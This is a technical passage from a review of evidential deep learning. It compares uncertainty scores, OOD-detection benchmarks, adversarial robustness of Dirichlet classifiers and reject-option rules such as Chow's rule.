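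Neither the largest mean probability nor the expected entropy exactly meets the requirement that uncertainty fall with the loss, because the loss still gives a small reward for strength (the sum of the Dirichlet parameters). With two classes and class 1 true, the output (65, 35) has a lower loss than (2, 1), 0.43 against 0.50, but it is more uncertain by both scores. Its largest mean probability is lower, 0.65 against 0.67, and its expected entropy is higher, 0.64 against 0.50 (own calculations).

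### A looser version that vacuity satisfies

The abstract of *Stop Guessing* states the principle less strictly than Papernotes does. Li and colleagues call a score valid if it decreases as samples approach the global optimum of the training objective. This wording could describe what happens to one example during training and doesn't necessarily compare different examples.

On that reading vacuity passes, provided that every Dirichlet parameter is at least 1. As noted earlier, the mean probability of the true class is then at most 1 − (K − 1)/S. Since the loss L is never lower than the negative logarithm of this mean probability, it follows that

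K/S ≤ K/(K − 1) × (1 − exp(−L)).

With ten classes, vacuity is at most 0.106 when the loss is 0.1 and at most 0.011 when the loss is 0.01 (own derivation). Any example whose loss approaches its minimum must therefore have almost no vacuity.

Vacuity also falls at each small step along the way if the evidence is exponential and the prediction is right. Suppose that gradient descent acts directly on the example's own logits. From the gradients given earlier, S then changes at the rate

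e_y²[ψ′(α_y) − ψ′(S)] − ψ′(S) Σ_{j≠y} e_j².

Because t × ψ′(t) decreases in t, ψ′(α_y) is greater than ψ′(S) × S/α_y, so the first term is greater than ψ′(S) × e_y²(S − α_y)/α_y. Here no wrong class has more evidence than the true one, so the first term is larger than the second (own derivation). As a result, S rises and vacuity falls. For a confidently wrong example, however, S can shrink at first as training removes the mistaken evidence.

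Ordinary cross-entropy gives no such guarantee. In their supplement, Chun and colleagues construct two sets of logits for which this loss tends to zero. In one, the true class's logit stays at 0 while the others fall without limit, so the evidence computed from the logits stays bounded. In the other, the true class's logit rises without limit while the others stay at 0, so the evidence grows without limit. Expected cross-entropy with α_k = e_k + 1 cannot tend to zero while the evidence stays bounded. In this respect, vacuity suits the evidential loss better than ordinary cross-entropy.

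The argument against vacuity therefore depends on the pairwise rule, which differential entropy and MPU also violate. If the rule covers only pairs that differ in one direction, as described above, MPU satisfies it, but vacuity and differential entropy still violate it.

### Why agreement with the loss should matter for new inputs

Even a score that followed the training loss perfectly might be unreliable on new inputs. The pairwise rule concerns training examples, which have labels, but an OOD input may belong to none of the K classes and so have no correct label and no loss to compare.

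A linear classifier without bias terms illustrates the gap. Suppose it gives a training input the logits (2, 0, 0). An input five times as far from the origin in the same direction gets (10, 0, 0), even if no training example is near it. With exponential evidence, MPU rises from 13 to about 44,000 and vacuity falls from 0.24 to 0.0001 (own calculations). All seven scores rate the distant input as at least as certain as the training input. Choosing a different formula cannot correct this, because the Dirichlet itself is highly concentrated. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) attributes the limited OOD detection of evidential networks to outputs that do not reflect how far a test example is from the training data. It adds this information separately by estimating the density of the training features around the test example.

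The idea has more support for new inputs from the familiar source. These inputs have a loss, although the user cannot see it, and a score that estimates it should help find the predictions most likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) shows that in selective prediction the loss behind the uncertainty score should match the task loss. That loss measures how bad a mistake is in use, and it may differ from the loss that trained the network. The paper also recommends total uncertainty for selective prediction. When the score is an entropy, total uncertainty depends only on the Dirichlet mean and not on the strength, which MPU includes as a factor. The paper finds that other tasks need other measures, which counts against using one criterion for every task.

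Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that a good negative log-likelihood, the quantity that ordinary cross-entropy measures, does not necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimates are useful for decisions.

In *Vicinal Label Supervision for Reliable Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation*, Li, Chen and Yue (2025), who wrote *Stop Guessing* with two others a year later, argue that hard labels, which name one class with full certainty, fail to capture epistemic uncertainty and also obscure aleatoric uncertainty. Expected cross-entropy is usually computed from hard labels. If they are right, a score that follows this loss closely does not obviously measure lack of knowledge, although it may still be a good guide to errors.

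### The benchmark results

Li and colleagues' main experiment applies four scores to the same trained model, so only the score varies. They trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 with expected cross-entropy and no penalty on the Dirichlet. The network classified 93.35% of test images correctly. They tested how well each score separated CIFAR-10 images from those in five other datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (German traffic signs), Places365 (scenes) and Food101 (dishes). A sixth test measured how well each score separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives AUPR in percent, taken from Papernotes.

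| Test | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy | MPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.96 | 84.28 | 87.32 | 87.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.45 | 86.73 | 88.11 | 88.92 |
| GTSRB | 69.64 | 86.35 | 87.30 | 88.71 |
| Places365 | 43.21 | 68.61 | 70.91 | 72.82 |
| Food101 | 45.65 | 76.81 | 78.64 | 79.79 |
| Misclassification | 96.63 | 99.09 | 99.31 | 99.41 |

Papernotes gives MPU's gain over vacuity on Places365 as 29.69 points, but the two entries differ by 29.61. The other stated gains match the entries to within rounding.

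The figures in the misclassification column would be implausibly high if errors were the positives, so the positives are evidently correct predictions. Random uncertainty scores would then reach 93.35%. If familiar images are the positives in the OOD tests, and the SVHN test used both standard test sets in full (10,000 and 26,032 images), random scores would reach 27.8% there (own calculations). Vacuity's 48.96% would then be poor but better than chance.

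MPU has the highest AUPR in all six tests, but its lead over differential entropy is small: 0.04 points on SVHN, 1.91 on Places365, and 1.06 on average over the five OOD sets. Papernotes doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. Some of that variation cancels because both scores come from the same model, and a lead in every test is some evidence of a real difference, though the 0.04-point lead on its own is not.

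Most of the improvement comes from dropping vacuity. Averaged over the five OOD sets, replacing vacuity with mutual information gains 25.8 points, 90% of the gain from replacing it with MPU (own calculation). This weakens the explanation based on the loss, because mutual information violates the requirement on the same pair that disqualified vacuity. If violating the requirement explained vacuity's poor results, mutual information should do badly too.

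Papernotes says that the four scores rank in the order the principle predicts, but the principle only divides scores into valid and invalid ones. It does not predict that MPU will beat differential entropy, or that mutual information will beat vacuity. Papernotes also reports that other training losses change the order, and presents this as support for matching the score to the loss. But one would expect the order to change on almost any view, because each loss leads a network to distribute its evidence differently. A stronger test would be to derive the consistent score for each loss in advance and check whether it performs best.

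The remaining results also favour MPU. Papernotes reports that MPU's lead grew when the familiar data had 100 classes, and that MPU was the best score under five levels each of noise, blur and changed brightness. In a video test, a model trained on the human actions in the UCF-101 collection had to recognise clips from another collection, HMDB-51, as unfamiliar. With MPU it reached an AUC of 77.67%, compared with 77.08% for DEAR, an earlier evidential method for action recognition. The macro-averaged F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and count all classes equally, were 78.31% for MPU and 77.24% for DEAR.

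The comparison, as Papernotes describes it, has no column for the largest mean probability. This is the most important control, because it requires no Dirichlet and the pairwise rule selects something very close to it. Without that column, the table cannot show whether MPU's result depends on the Dirichlet strength.

### Why vacuity does so badly

Let E be the total evidence and E_w the part of it that goes to classes other than the predicted one. Then

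MPU = (K − 1)E − KE_w.

If only one class has evidence, MPU is K − 1 times the total evidence, so it ranks inputs in the same order as vacuity (own derivation). A 38-point gap on SVHN therefore requires many images with substantial evidence for several classes.

A network trained without a penalty could plausibly give an unfamiliar image more total evidence than a familiar one, since Chen and colleagues found far more wrong-class evidence when they removed the 2018 penalty. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image 199 units of evidence for one class, and an unfamiliar image 149 for one class and 99 for another. Vacuity is 0.048 for the familiar image and 0.039 for the unfamiliar one, so it wrongly rates the unfamiliar image as less uncertain. MPU ranks them correctly, at 1,791 and 1,242, as does the largest mean probability, at 0.96 and 0.58 (own calculations).

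Other results also suggest that vacuity's failure is specific to this kind of training. In the R-EDL paper, vacuity did far better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the squared-error loss and the 2018 penalty. It did poorly in the speech experiment by Hayta and colleagues, who, like Li and colleagues, used expected cross-entropy without a penalty.

Conflicting evidence cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it should have hurt mutual information almost as much. For the two images above, mutual information is 0.018 and 0.015, so it makes the same mistake as vacuity (own calculation). This is true in general. Multiplying mutual information by the strength gives

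S × (mutual information) = Σ_k g(α_k) − g(S), where g(t) = t[ψ(t + 1) − log t].

g(t) lies between 0.42 and 0.5 when t is at least 1. With ten classes, the product therefore lies between about 3.7 and 4.5 for every possible output, so mutual information is nearly a constant divided by S. An input with at least 21% more strength than another has lower vacuity and lower mutual information, however the evidence is divided among the classes (own derivation).

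AUPR depends only on the order of the scores, so the 35-point gap between vacuity and mutual information on SVHN must come entirely from pairs of images whose strengths are within 21% of each other. Strengths usually vary far more than that, as Chen and colleagues' averages for familiar and OOD images suggest.

One possible cause is a detail of the code, a cap on the logits that programmers sometimes add to keep the exponential function from overflowing. If the cap were 10, no class could have more than about 22,026 units of evidence, and many familiar and unfamiliar images might reach that limit. Suppose a familiar image has the maximum evidence for one class and none for the others, while an unfamiliar image has the same maximum and 10 units for each of the other nine classes. The unfamiliar image's strength is only 0.4% higher, but that is enough for vacuity to make it look very slightly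 more certain, whereas mutual information, differential entropy and MPU all make it look less certain (own calculations).

Another possibility is that the experiment computed the Dirichlet parameters differently. Papernotes defines α_k as e_k + 1, but its formula for vacuity on the same page puts the 1 inside the exponential, as exp(z_k + 1). This may be only a misprint, and it would not change vacuity's ranking. But if the experiment used α_k = exp(z_k + 1), parameters could fall below 1 and the limit on mutual information would no longer apply. Mutual information and differential entropy would then depend strongly on how close the wrong classes' parameters are to zero.

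Histograms of the Dirichlet strength for familiar and unfamiliar images would help decide between these explanations. Without them, the experiment is good evidence against using vacuity with that model, but weak evidence that vacuity fails because it violates the pairwise rule.

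## Detecting unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

An evidential network with no evidence outputs the flat Dirichlet, so low evidence is the natural warning sign for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. But the training loss compares outputs with labels only at the training inputs, and the usual penalties on evidence also apply only there, so training does not directly reward low evidence on OOD inputs. Two networks that agree on every training example have the same loss, even if one gives no evidence to some distant input and the other gives it a million units. Weight decay is the only common term that does not refer to particular inputs, and it penalises large weights rather than high evidence.

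### Why evidence may fall anyway

Evidence could still be low on unfamiliar inputs because of how a network computes it. The last layer adds up learned features,

z_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj φ_j,

where φ_j is the strength of feature j in the input and b_k is a constant, the bias. If the features are specific to the known classes, an unrelated image activates few of them and its logits stay near the biases. The softmax discards this information. Logits of (10, 5) and (−5, −10) both give class 1 a softmax probability of 0.993, but with exponential evidence the vacuity is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.997 in the second (own calculation).

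In the CIFAR-10 networks that Chen and colleagues trained with the 2018 penalty, OOD images received on average about a tenth as much evidence as familiar images. Their average was still 29 units, which with ten classes gives a vacuity of only 0.26 (own calculation).

How far the evidence falls depends partly on the biases and the evidence function. Suppose an image has none of the features that a ten-class network detects. If all the biases are −3, exponential evidence gives a vacuity of 0.95. If they are 0, vacuity is 0.5 with exponential evidence, 0.59 with softplus and 1 with ReLU (own calculations). Few if any training images lack all the features, so the training data hardly constrain the network's output for such an image.

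Many unfamiliar images also share features with familiar ones. A network that separates cars from animals by looking for wheels will find evidence for "car" in a pram. It could learn to tell prams from cars, but the loss does not reward this when the training data contains no prams. Researchers therefore distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the familiar classes, from far-OOD inputs, which do not.

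A network can assign high evidence to inputs with unusually large values because of how it extrapolates. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Along any straight line away from the origin, the input eventually stays in one region, where each logit has the form a_k t + b_k, with t the distance. Evidence can vanish along that line only if none of the slopes a_k is positive. With a slope of 0.1 and no bias, a distance of 100 produces 10 units of ReLU evidence or 22,026 units of exponential evidence (own derivation). This problem is more serious for measurements with no upper limit than for pixels, whose values have a fixed range.

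An input can have a large margin and still be far from the training data. Suppose two classes cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a classifier gives them the logits x and −x, where x is the first coordinate. The boundary is the vertical axis. A point at (100, 0) is 99 away from the nearest cluster's centre, yet its margin is 200, compared with 2 at that centre. The margin depends only on the distance from the boundary, so it can be largest where there are no data.

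### Training on chosen OOD examples

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs in the loss, as prior networks do. Malinin and Gales's first version minimised the KL divergence of a target Dirichlet from the network's output Dirichlet, and their second version swapped the two distributions. Ulmer and colleagues explain that the first version can create a target with several peaks.

Suppose that half the labels at a familiar input are class 1 and half are class 2, with targets of (101, 1) and (1, 101). Under the first version, the best single output is about (0.21, 0.21), whose density is concentrated near probabilities 0 and 1. Its strength is 0.42, lower than the flat Dirichlet's strength of 2, so the ambiguous familiar input appears to have less support than an OOD input should. With the divergence reversed, the best output is the average of the two targets, (51, 51), which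 correctly represents a well-supported tie (own calculations).

Nandy and colleagues chose a different target for OOD inputs. Their loss rewards even class probabilities and penalises the Dirichlet's strength, which moves the density to the edges of the space of probability vectors, where at least one class has a probability of zero. They wanted to distinguish OOD inputs from familiar inputs whose density is merely spread out. Density at the edges requires Dirichlet parameters below 1, which the rule α_k = e_k + 1 cannot produce.

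Training on OOD examples can teach the network features it would otherwise ignore, such as those that distinguish prams from cars. But it controls the evidence only on inputs that resemble those examples. A network that has learned to output little evidence for photographs of objects outside its classes may still output a lot for random noise or an X-ray.

### Estimating the density of the training data

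Posterior networks base their evidence on the density of the training data in feature space, so the evidence is low over most of that space. This does not guarantee low evidence over most of the input space. If an encoder keeps only the first of two coordinates, the input (1, 100) gets the same features as the training example (1, 0), so any density estimate over those features assigns both the same density, and therefore the same evidence. The implementation in *probly* reduces each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 6, and each ImageNet photograph to 16, so many differences between images must be lost. Keeping more dimensions preserves more information but makes the density harder to estimate, a difficulty Yoon and Kim (2025) also note in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*.

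Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) applies the same idea to an ordinary softmax network. It fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features and treats a low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. To keep distant inputs from receiving similar features, it uses residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. DDU produces no Dirichlet, so any advantage over an evidential network would come from the density estimate and the constraints on the features.

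### More flexible distributions

Yoon and Kim's flexible method, F-EDL, predicts a mixture of K Dirichlets instead of a single Dirichlet. In addition to the parameters α_k, the network outputs a positive number τ and weights p_k that sum to one. The kth Dirichlet has weight p_k, and its parameters are α with τ added to the kth entry. With α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 20 and weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the mixture has one peak near certainty for class 1 and another near certainty for class 2.

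F-EDL's loss combines the expected squared error with the squared error of the weights p_k. Both terms apply only to training inputs, so the richer distribution adds no new training incentive for low evidence elsewhere. However, the method also uses spectral normalisation, which limits how fast the logits can grow away from the data.

An ablation in the same paper suggests that the mixture is not the main source of improvement. Yoon and Kim trained on Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to MNIST, and used Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing as the OOD data. AUPR was 92.23% for the original evidential method and 99.76% for F-EDL. F-EDL still reached 97.91% when they set τ to 1 and each p_k to α_k/S, which reduces the mixture to an ordinary Dirichlet. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without the added flexibility (own calculation). The spectral normalisation, the changed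 loss and the different uncertainty score could all have contributed.

The table gives AUPR in percent for the main comparisons, with familiar images as the positives. DAEDL is Yoon and Kim's earlier density-aware method.

| Familiar and OOD data | Dropout | Original evidential | R-EDL | DAEDL | F-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 51.39 | 79.12 | 85.00 | 85.54 | 91.20 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 45.57 | 84.18 | 87.73 | 88.19 | 88.37 |
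| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 71.83 | 56.21 | 61.80 | 72.07 | 75.35 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 74.93 | 70.13 | 69.78 | 77.40 | 80.58 |
| Dirty-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 94.68 | 92.23 | 90.91 | 99.44 | 99.76 |

F-EDL scores highest throughout, but its lead over DAEDL ranges from almost six points in the first row to 0.18 points in the second. Yoon and Kim took the CIFAR-10 baselines from earlier papers instead of retraining the networks, and some are weak. Dropout's 45.57%, for example, is worse than chance, because random scores would reach 50% at separating equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, the baselines don't come from earlier papers, and dropout beats both the original method and R-EDL.

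Softmax scores are also competitive where the paper includes them. On Dirty-MNIST, the highest softmax probability scored 98.10%, well above the original evidential method and R-EDL and slightly below DDU's 98.49%. It also beat the original evidential method at distinguishing clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, at all five levels of corruption. At the most severe level, it scored 75.01%, compared with 70.21% for the original method and 78.72% for F-EDL.

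Rare classes make OOD detection harder because the network has seen few examples of them and may treat them as unfamiliar. When Yoon and Kim made CIFAR-10 heavily imbalanced, F-EDL's AUPR against SVHN fell from 91.20% to 62.56%, although it remained about ten points ahead of the other methods.

Yoon and Kim also report that F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while that of the original method and DAEDL did not fall reliably. Critics of evidential learning ask for this behaviour, but a more accurate network could produce it even if its strength did not reflect the amount of data. F-EDL's score adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and these variances shrink when predictions become more decisive, even if the strength does not change. For an ordinary two-class Dirichlet with a strength of 10, the score falls from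 0.044 to 0.009 as the mean goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.95, 0.05) (own calculation). Yoon and Kim acknowledge that F-EDL still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

### Comparisons with ordinary networks and ensembles

The *probly* benchmark is a better test of evidential networks against other methods, because it trains them all under one protocol. It uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with equal numbers of familiar and OOD images in each test. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with familiar ones, and NINCO, whose images were all checked for familiar objects. The far-OOD sets are Textures and iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals.

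The table gives average AUROC in percent over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Ordinary network, temperature-scaled | 87.4 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
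| Evidential network | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The evidential network did worse than the ordinary one in every column. With CIFAR-10, the 2.2-point gap on far-OOD images was no larger than the variation between runs, but the ImageNet gaps of about four points were much larger than that variation. Temperature scaling, which divides the ordinary network's logits by one constant, widened the gap on ImageNet without changing any prediction.

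The density-based methods had mixed results. DDU beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was better only for far-OOD images and almost ten points worse for near ones. This may be because images of similar objects receive features close to those of familiar classes, where the density is high. The posterior network was barely better than chance on ImageNet. A later version, the natural posterior network, had an AUROC of only 22.0% on far-OOD images with CIFAR-10, so it usually scored the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

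Ensemble methods took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 for a single network, and need ten passes for each prediction. An ensemble with one shared body and ten separate last layers lost the ensemble's advantage, scoring 49.8% on far-OOD images with CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

The choice of score affects ensembles as much as it affects Dirichlet networks. The credal score uses the same ten trained networks as the ordinary ensemble, but it takes the range of probabilities they give each class and subtracts the lowest entropy possible within those ranges from the highest. On far-OOD images with CIFAR-10, switching to this score added 2.4 points, more than the ensemble had gained over a single network. A poor score can also remove the ensemble's advantage. When the researchers replaced the entropy-based score with one based on the most likely class, the ensemble's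 AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.1% to 79.9%. The replacement score is zero whenever all ten networks favour the same class, so many images tie.

These results do not cover every kind of evidential network. The benchmark trained its evidential network with expected squared error, exponential evidence and the 2018 penalty, and scored it by vacuity. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues improved OOD detection by removing this penalty, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of score made a large difference. The benchmark generally took its settings from the original papers, but the 2018 experiments had at most ten classes, so they offered little guidance for ImageNet. None of this explains the posterior network's results, because that method used expected cross-entropy with an entropy term.

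Hüllermeier, a critic of evidential learning, co-wrote the benchmark, as did Löhr, who also worked on credal relative likelihood, the method with the highest AUROC for near-OOD images on ImageNet (80.6%). *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive OOD detection for a method that derives ranges of probabilities from a single network. But in the *probly* benchmark, which shares several of its authors, that method reached only 60.0% on far-OOD images with CIFAR-10 and 67.8% with ImageNet. A method can evidently look much stronger in the paper that introduces it than in a wider comparison.

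In the benchmark, an ordinary network did better than the evidential network and takes as little compute to run. This weakens Shen and colleagues' recommendation of evidential networks as efficient OOD detectors, at least for the original loss scored by vacuity.

### Inputs altered to deceive a network

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to cause a mistake. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within a set radius. The altered image may look the same to a person.

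In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested whether Dirichlet scores remain useful under such attacks. They compared the original evidential method, a posterior network, a prior network and a distilled ensemble. The table shows how well differential entropy separated right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, measured by AUPR in percent.

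| Attack radius | Evidential | Posterior | Prior | Distilled ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 92.9 | 97.6 |
| 0.1 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 77.7 | 91.8 |
| 0.2 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 60.5 | 78.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 37.6 | 18.1 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the decline in AUPR reflects the falling accuracy rather than a failure of the uncertainty score. Kopetzki and colleagues describe wrong predictions as the positives, but AUPR values near zero under the strongest attacks make sense only if correct predictions are the positives. Random scores would then have an AUPR equal to the accuracy, which also fell sharply. If only 1% of predictions are still correct, even a detector that works better than chance can have a very low AUPR. The figures still show that a user could no longer rely on low uncertainty as a sign of a correct prediction.

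In a second test, Kopetzki and colleagues checked whether the scores could identify the altered inputs themselves. They found that attacks that reduced accuracy more were not correspondingly easier to detect. In one example, small changes to an image of a frog made a network classify it as a deer or a bird, with a Dirichlet strength at least as high as for the original. Posterior networks and distilled ensembles were better at detecting a weaker attack that takes only one step.

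This failure occurs because all the scores treat the classes alike. If an attack changes the Dirichlet parameters from (101, 1, 1) to (1, 101, 1), the prediction changes but vacuity, differential entropy and every other score stay the same. An attacker can therefore cause a mistake by moving evidence from one class to another, without reducing the total.

Kopetzki and colleagues also designed attacks on the uncertainty score itself that make OOD inputs look certain and familiar inputs look uncertain. They conclude that, under such attacks, Dirichlet models with standard training do not reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar data. The prior network was slightly more robust to attacks on its predictions, perhaps because training on OOD examples acted as a mild form of robust training.

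*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) presents a more recent defence, C-EDL, which works on a network that is already trained. C-EDL transforms each input in several ways that should not change its class, passes each version through the network, and reduces the evidence if the outputs conflict.

One part of the conflict measure is the standard deviation of each Dirichlet parameter across the versions, divided by its mean and averaged over the classes. It is 0.60 for two versions with outputs (20, 1, 1) and (1, 20, 1), and 0 for two identical outputs (own calculation). The other part measures whether competing classes both have substantial evidence. An adversarial change often depends on exact pixel values, so a small transformation can disrupt it, while an ordinary familiar image should give much the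 same output each time.

Barker and colleagues measure success by coverage, the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts. Across their datasets and attacks, the largest reductions in coverage they report for C-EDL are about 55% for OOD inputs and about 90% for adversarial ones. They also report little loss of coverage or accuracy on familiar data.

C-EDL needs several passes through the network, so it loses part of the speed that makes evidential networks attractive. It also cannot detect a mistake that the network makes on every transformed version of an image. If an unfamiliar object has features that reliably produce evidence for a known class, the network will predict that class for every version and the conflict will be low. An attacker who knows the transformations could search for a change to the image that deceives the network in the same way on every version.

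## Rejecting doubtful predictions

A classifier that can reject predictions should withhold those most likely to be wrong on familiar data, such as when two skin conditions score almost equally. It should also withhold predictions for unfamiliar inputs, which may belong to none of its classes, making any answer wrong. A score that is good at finding these errors on familiar data may be poor at finding unfamiliar inputs.

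Coverage is the fraction of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. If every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions. A system that accepts 800 of 1,000 predictions, 40 of them wrong, has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. Rejecting more inputs usually lowers the risk, so a designer has to decide how much coverage to give up. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to make this choice. The designer can assign a loss to each rejection, maximise coverage under a limit on risk, or minimise risk while keeping a minimum coverage.

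### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If p_k is the true probability of class k at some input, predicting class k costs 1 − p_k on average. The best prediction is therefore the most probable class, and the system should accept it when its expected cost is no more than c:

max_k p_k ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces to a 1957 paper. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.8. With these penalties, the threshold depends only on c, because the probabilities p_k already account for class frequencies, although Rabanser writes that it also depends on how common the classes are.

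Ranking inputs by their largest probability is also best if the designer fixes the coverage instead of the penalty for rejection. Swapping an accepted input for a rejected one with a higher largest probability would leave coverage unchanged and lower the error rate (own derivation).

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over p, so the expected probability of error when predicting class k is the average of 1 − p_k over that distribution. This equals 1 − m_k, where m_k is the mean of p_k. The spread has no effect because 1 − p_k is linear in p. For example, the Dirichlets (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) both give an expected probability of error of 0.5 for the first class, so Chow's rule either rejects both predictions or accepts both.

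Vacuity and MPU can therefore conflict with Chow's rule. The Dirichlet (10, 1, 1) has a largest mean of 0.83 and (100, 40, 1) has one of 0.71, so Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the first and rejects the second. But (100, 40, 1) is more certain by both vacuity and MPU, so no threshold on either score would accept only (10, 1, 1). Suppose that each Dirichlet is the output for half of all inputs, the means equal the true class probabilities, and the system can accept only half of the inputs. The error rate on accepted inputs is then 16.7% with Chow's rule and 29.1% with vacuity or MPU (own calculations).

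The entropy of the mean also ignores the spread, but with three or more classes it can rank predictions differently from Chow's rule. For the means (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.45, 0), the entropies are 0.95 and 0.69. Rejecting by entropy would therefore remove the first prediction before the second, although the second is more likely to be wrong (own calculation).

### When the spread could still help

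Chow's rule assumes that the class probabilities are right, but a trained network only estimates them. Suppose that, among predictions with a mean of 0.8, those with high Dirichlet strength are right 90% of the time and those with low strength 70%. A system with a threshold of 0.8 should accept only the high-strength ones. Hoarau's epistemic calibration rules out this kind of discrepancy. But the example does not justify vacuity or MPU as they stand, because their formulas fix in advance how much the strength counts. A designer could instead use labelled data to estimate how often predictions with a given mean and strength are right, and apply Chow's rule to that estimate.

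Recalibrating the confidence scores alone may not be enough because, as Rabanser points out, any adjustment that preserves their order also preserves their ranking errors. Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it can change the order when there are three or more classes. For example, the logits (3, 2, −20) and (2, 0, 0) give largest probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reverses the order, giving 0.62 and 0.58 (own calculation).

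Unfamiliar inputs are another case in which the mean can mislead. Let q be the probability that an input belongs to none of the known classes. The prediction is then right with probability (1 − q)m_ŷ, and the system should accept it when

(1 − q)m_ŷ ≥ 1 − c.

With a threshold of 0.8, a prediction with a mean of 0.95 is acceptable if q is 0.1 but not if q is 0.2 (own derivation). Vacuity could help estimate q, provided that unfamiliar inputs receive less evidence. MPU is less suitable because its strength factor has no upper limit, whereas 1 − q cannot exceed 1. Under MPU, enough evidence can therefore make up for a mean that does not clearly favour one class, which should not happen here.

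The spread of the Dirichlet also matters if the system can gather more information before deciding. The Dirichlets (1, 1) and (100, 100) both have a mean of one half. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0.4 for a rejection and 0.1 for an inquiry that reveals the exact class probabilities. Making the inquiry and then choosing the best action gives an average total loss of 0.34 for (1, 1) and 0.50 for (100, 100), so the system should investigate the first input and reject the second immediately (own calculations). This works only if the Dirichlet's strength reflects how uncertain the class probabilities are given what the network has learned, which the usual training does not ensure. The Dirichlet also doesn't measure the value of a different kind of test, such as a biopsy, which might settle a diagnosis even when there is strong evidence that the scan alone leaves the classes equally likely.

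### Speech commands

In the speech experiment discussed earlier, Hayta and colleagues compared two uncertainty scores, the entropy of the mean and vacuity, on nine versions of the same network, including an ordinary softmax classifier. They sorted the test recordings by each score and found the largest coverage at which the accepted predictions reached a target accuracy. The table shows the percentage of all recordings that seven of the models accepted and classified correctly at a 99.9% target. "Penalty" in the table refers to the 2018 penalty on wrong-class evidence.

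| Dirichlet parameters | Loss | Penalty | Entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(z_k), ordinary softmax | Cross-entropy of the mean | No | 88.41 | 62.00 |
| exp(z_k) | Cross-entropy of the mean | Yes | 84.53 | 80.36 |
| exp(z_k) | Expected cross-entropy | No | 87.76 | 50.81 |
| softplus(z_k) | Cross-entropy of the mean | No | 87.64 | 52.87 |
| softplus(z_k) + 1 | Cross-entropy of the mean | No | 83.55 | 83.55 |
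| softplus(z_k) + 1 | Expected cross-entropy | Yes | 81.61 | 81.62 |
| softplus(z_k) + 1 | Expected squared error | Yes | 80.93 | 80.93 |

The ordinary softmax classifier with entropy did best. It led the evidential model with expected cross-entropy and the penalty by 6.8 points, more than the variation between runs would explain. At a target of 99%, the lead was only 0.7 points. Vacuity did not beat entropy by more than 0.01 points at the strictest target in any of the nine models.

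The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the constant 1, and vacuity did far better in the fifth, which includes it. Vacuity follows the mean only when the constant is present, because only then does a decisive mean require a lot of evidence. Its good result in the fifth row therefore doesn't indicate that the strength carries information beyond the mean.

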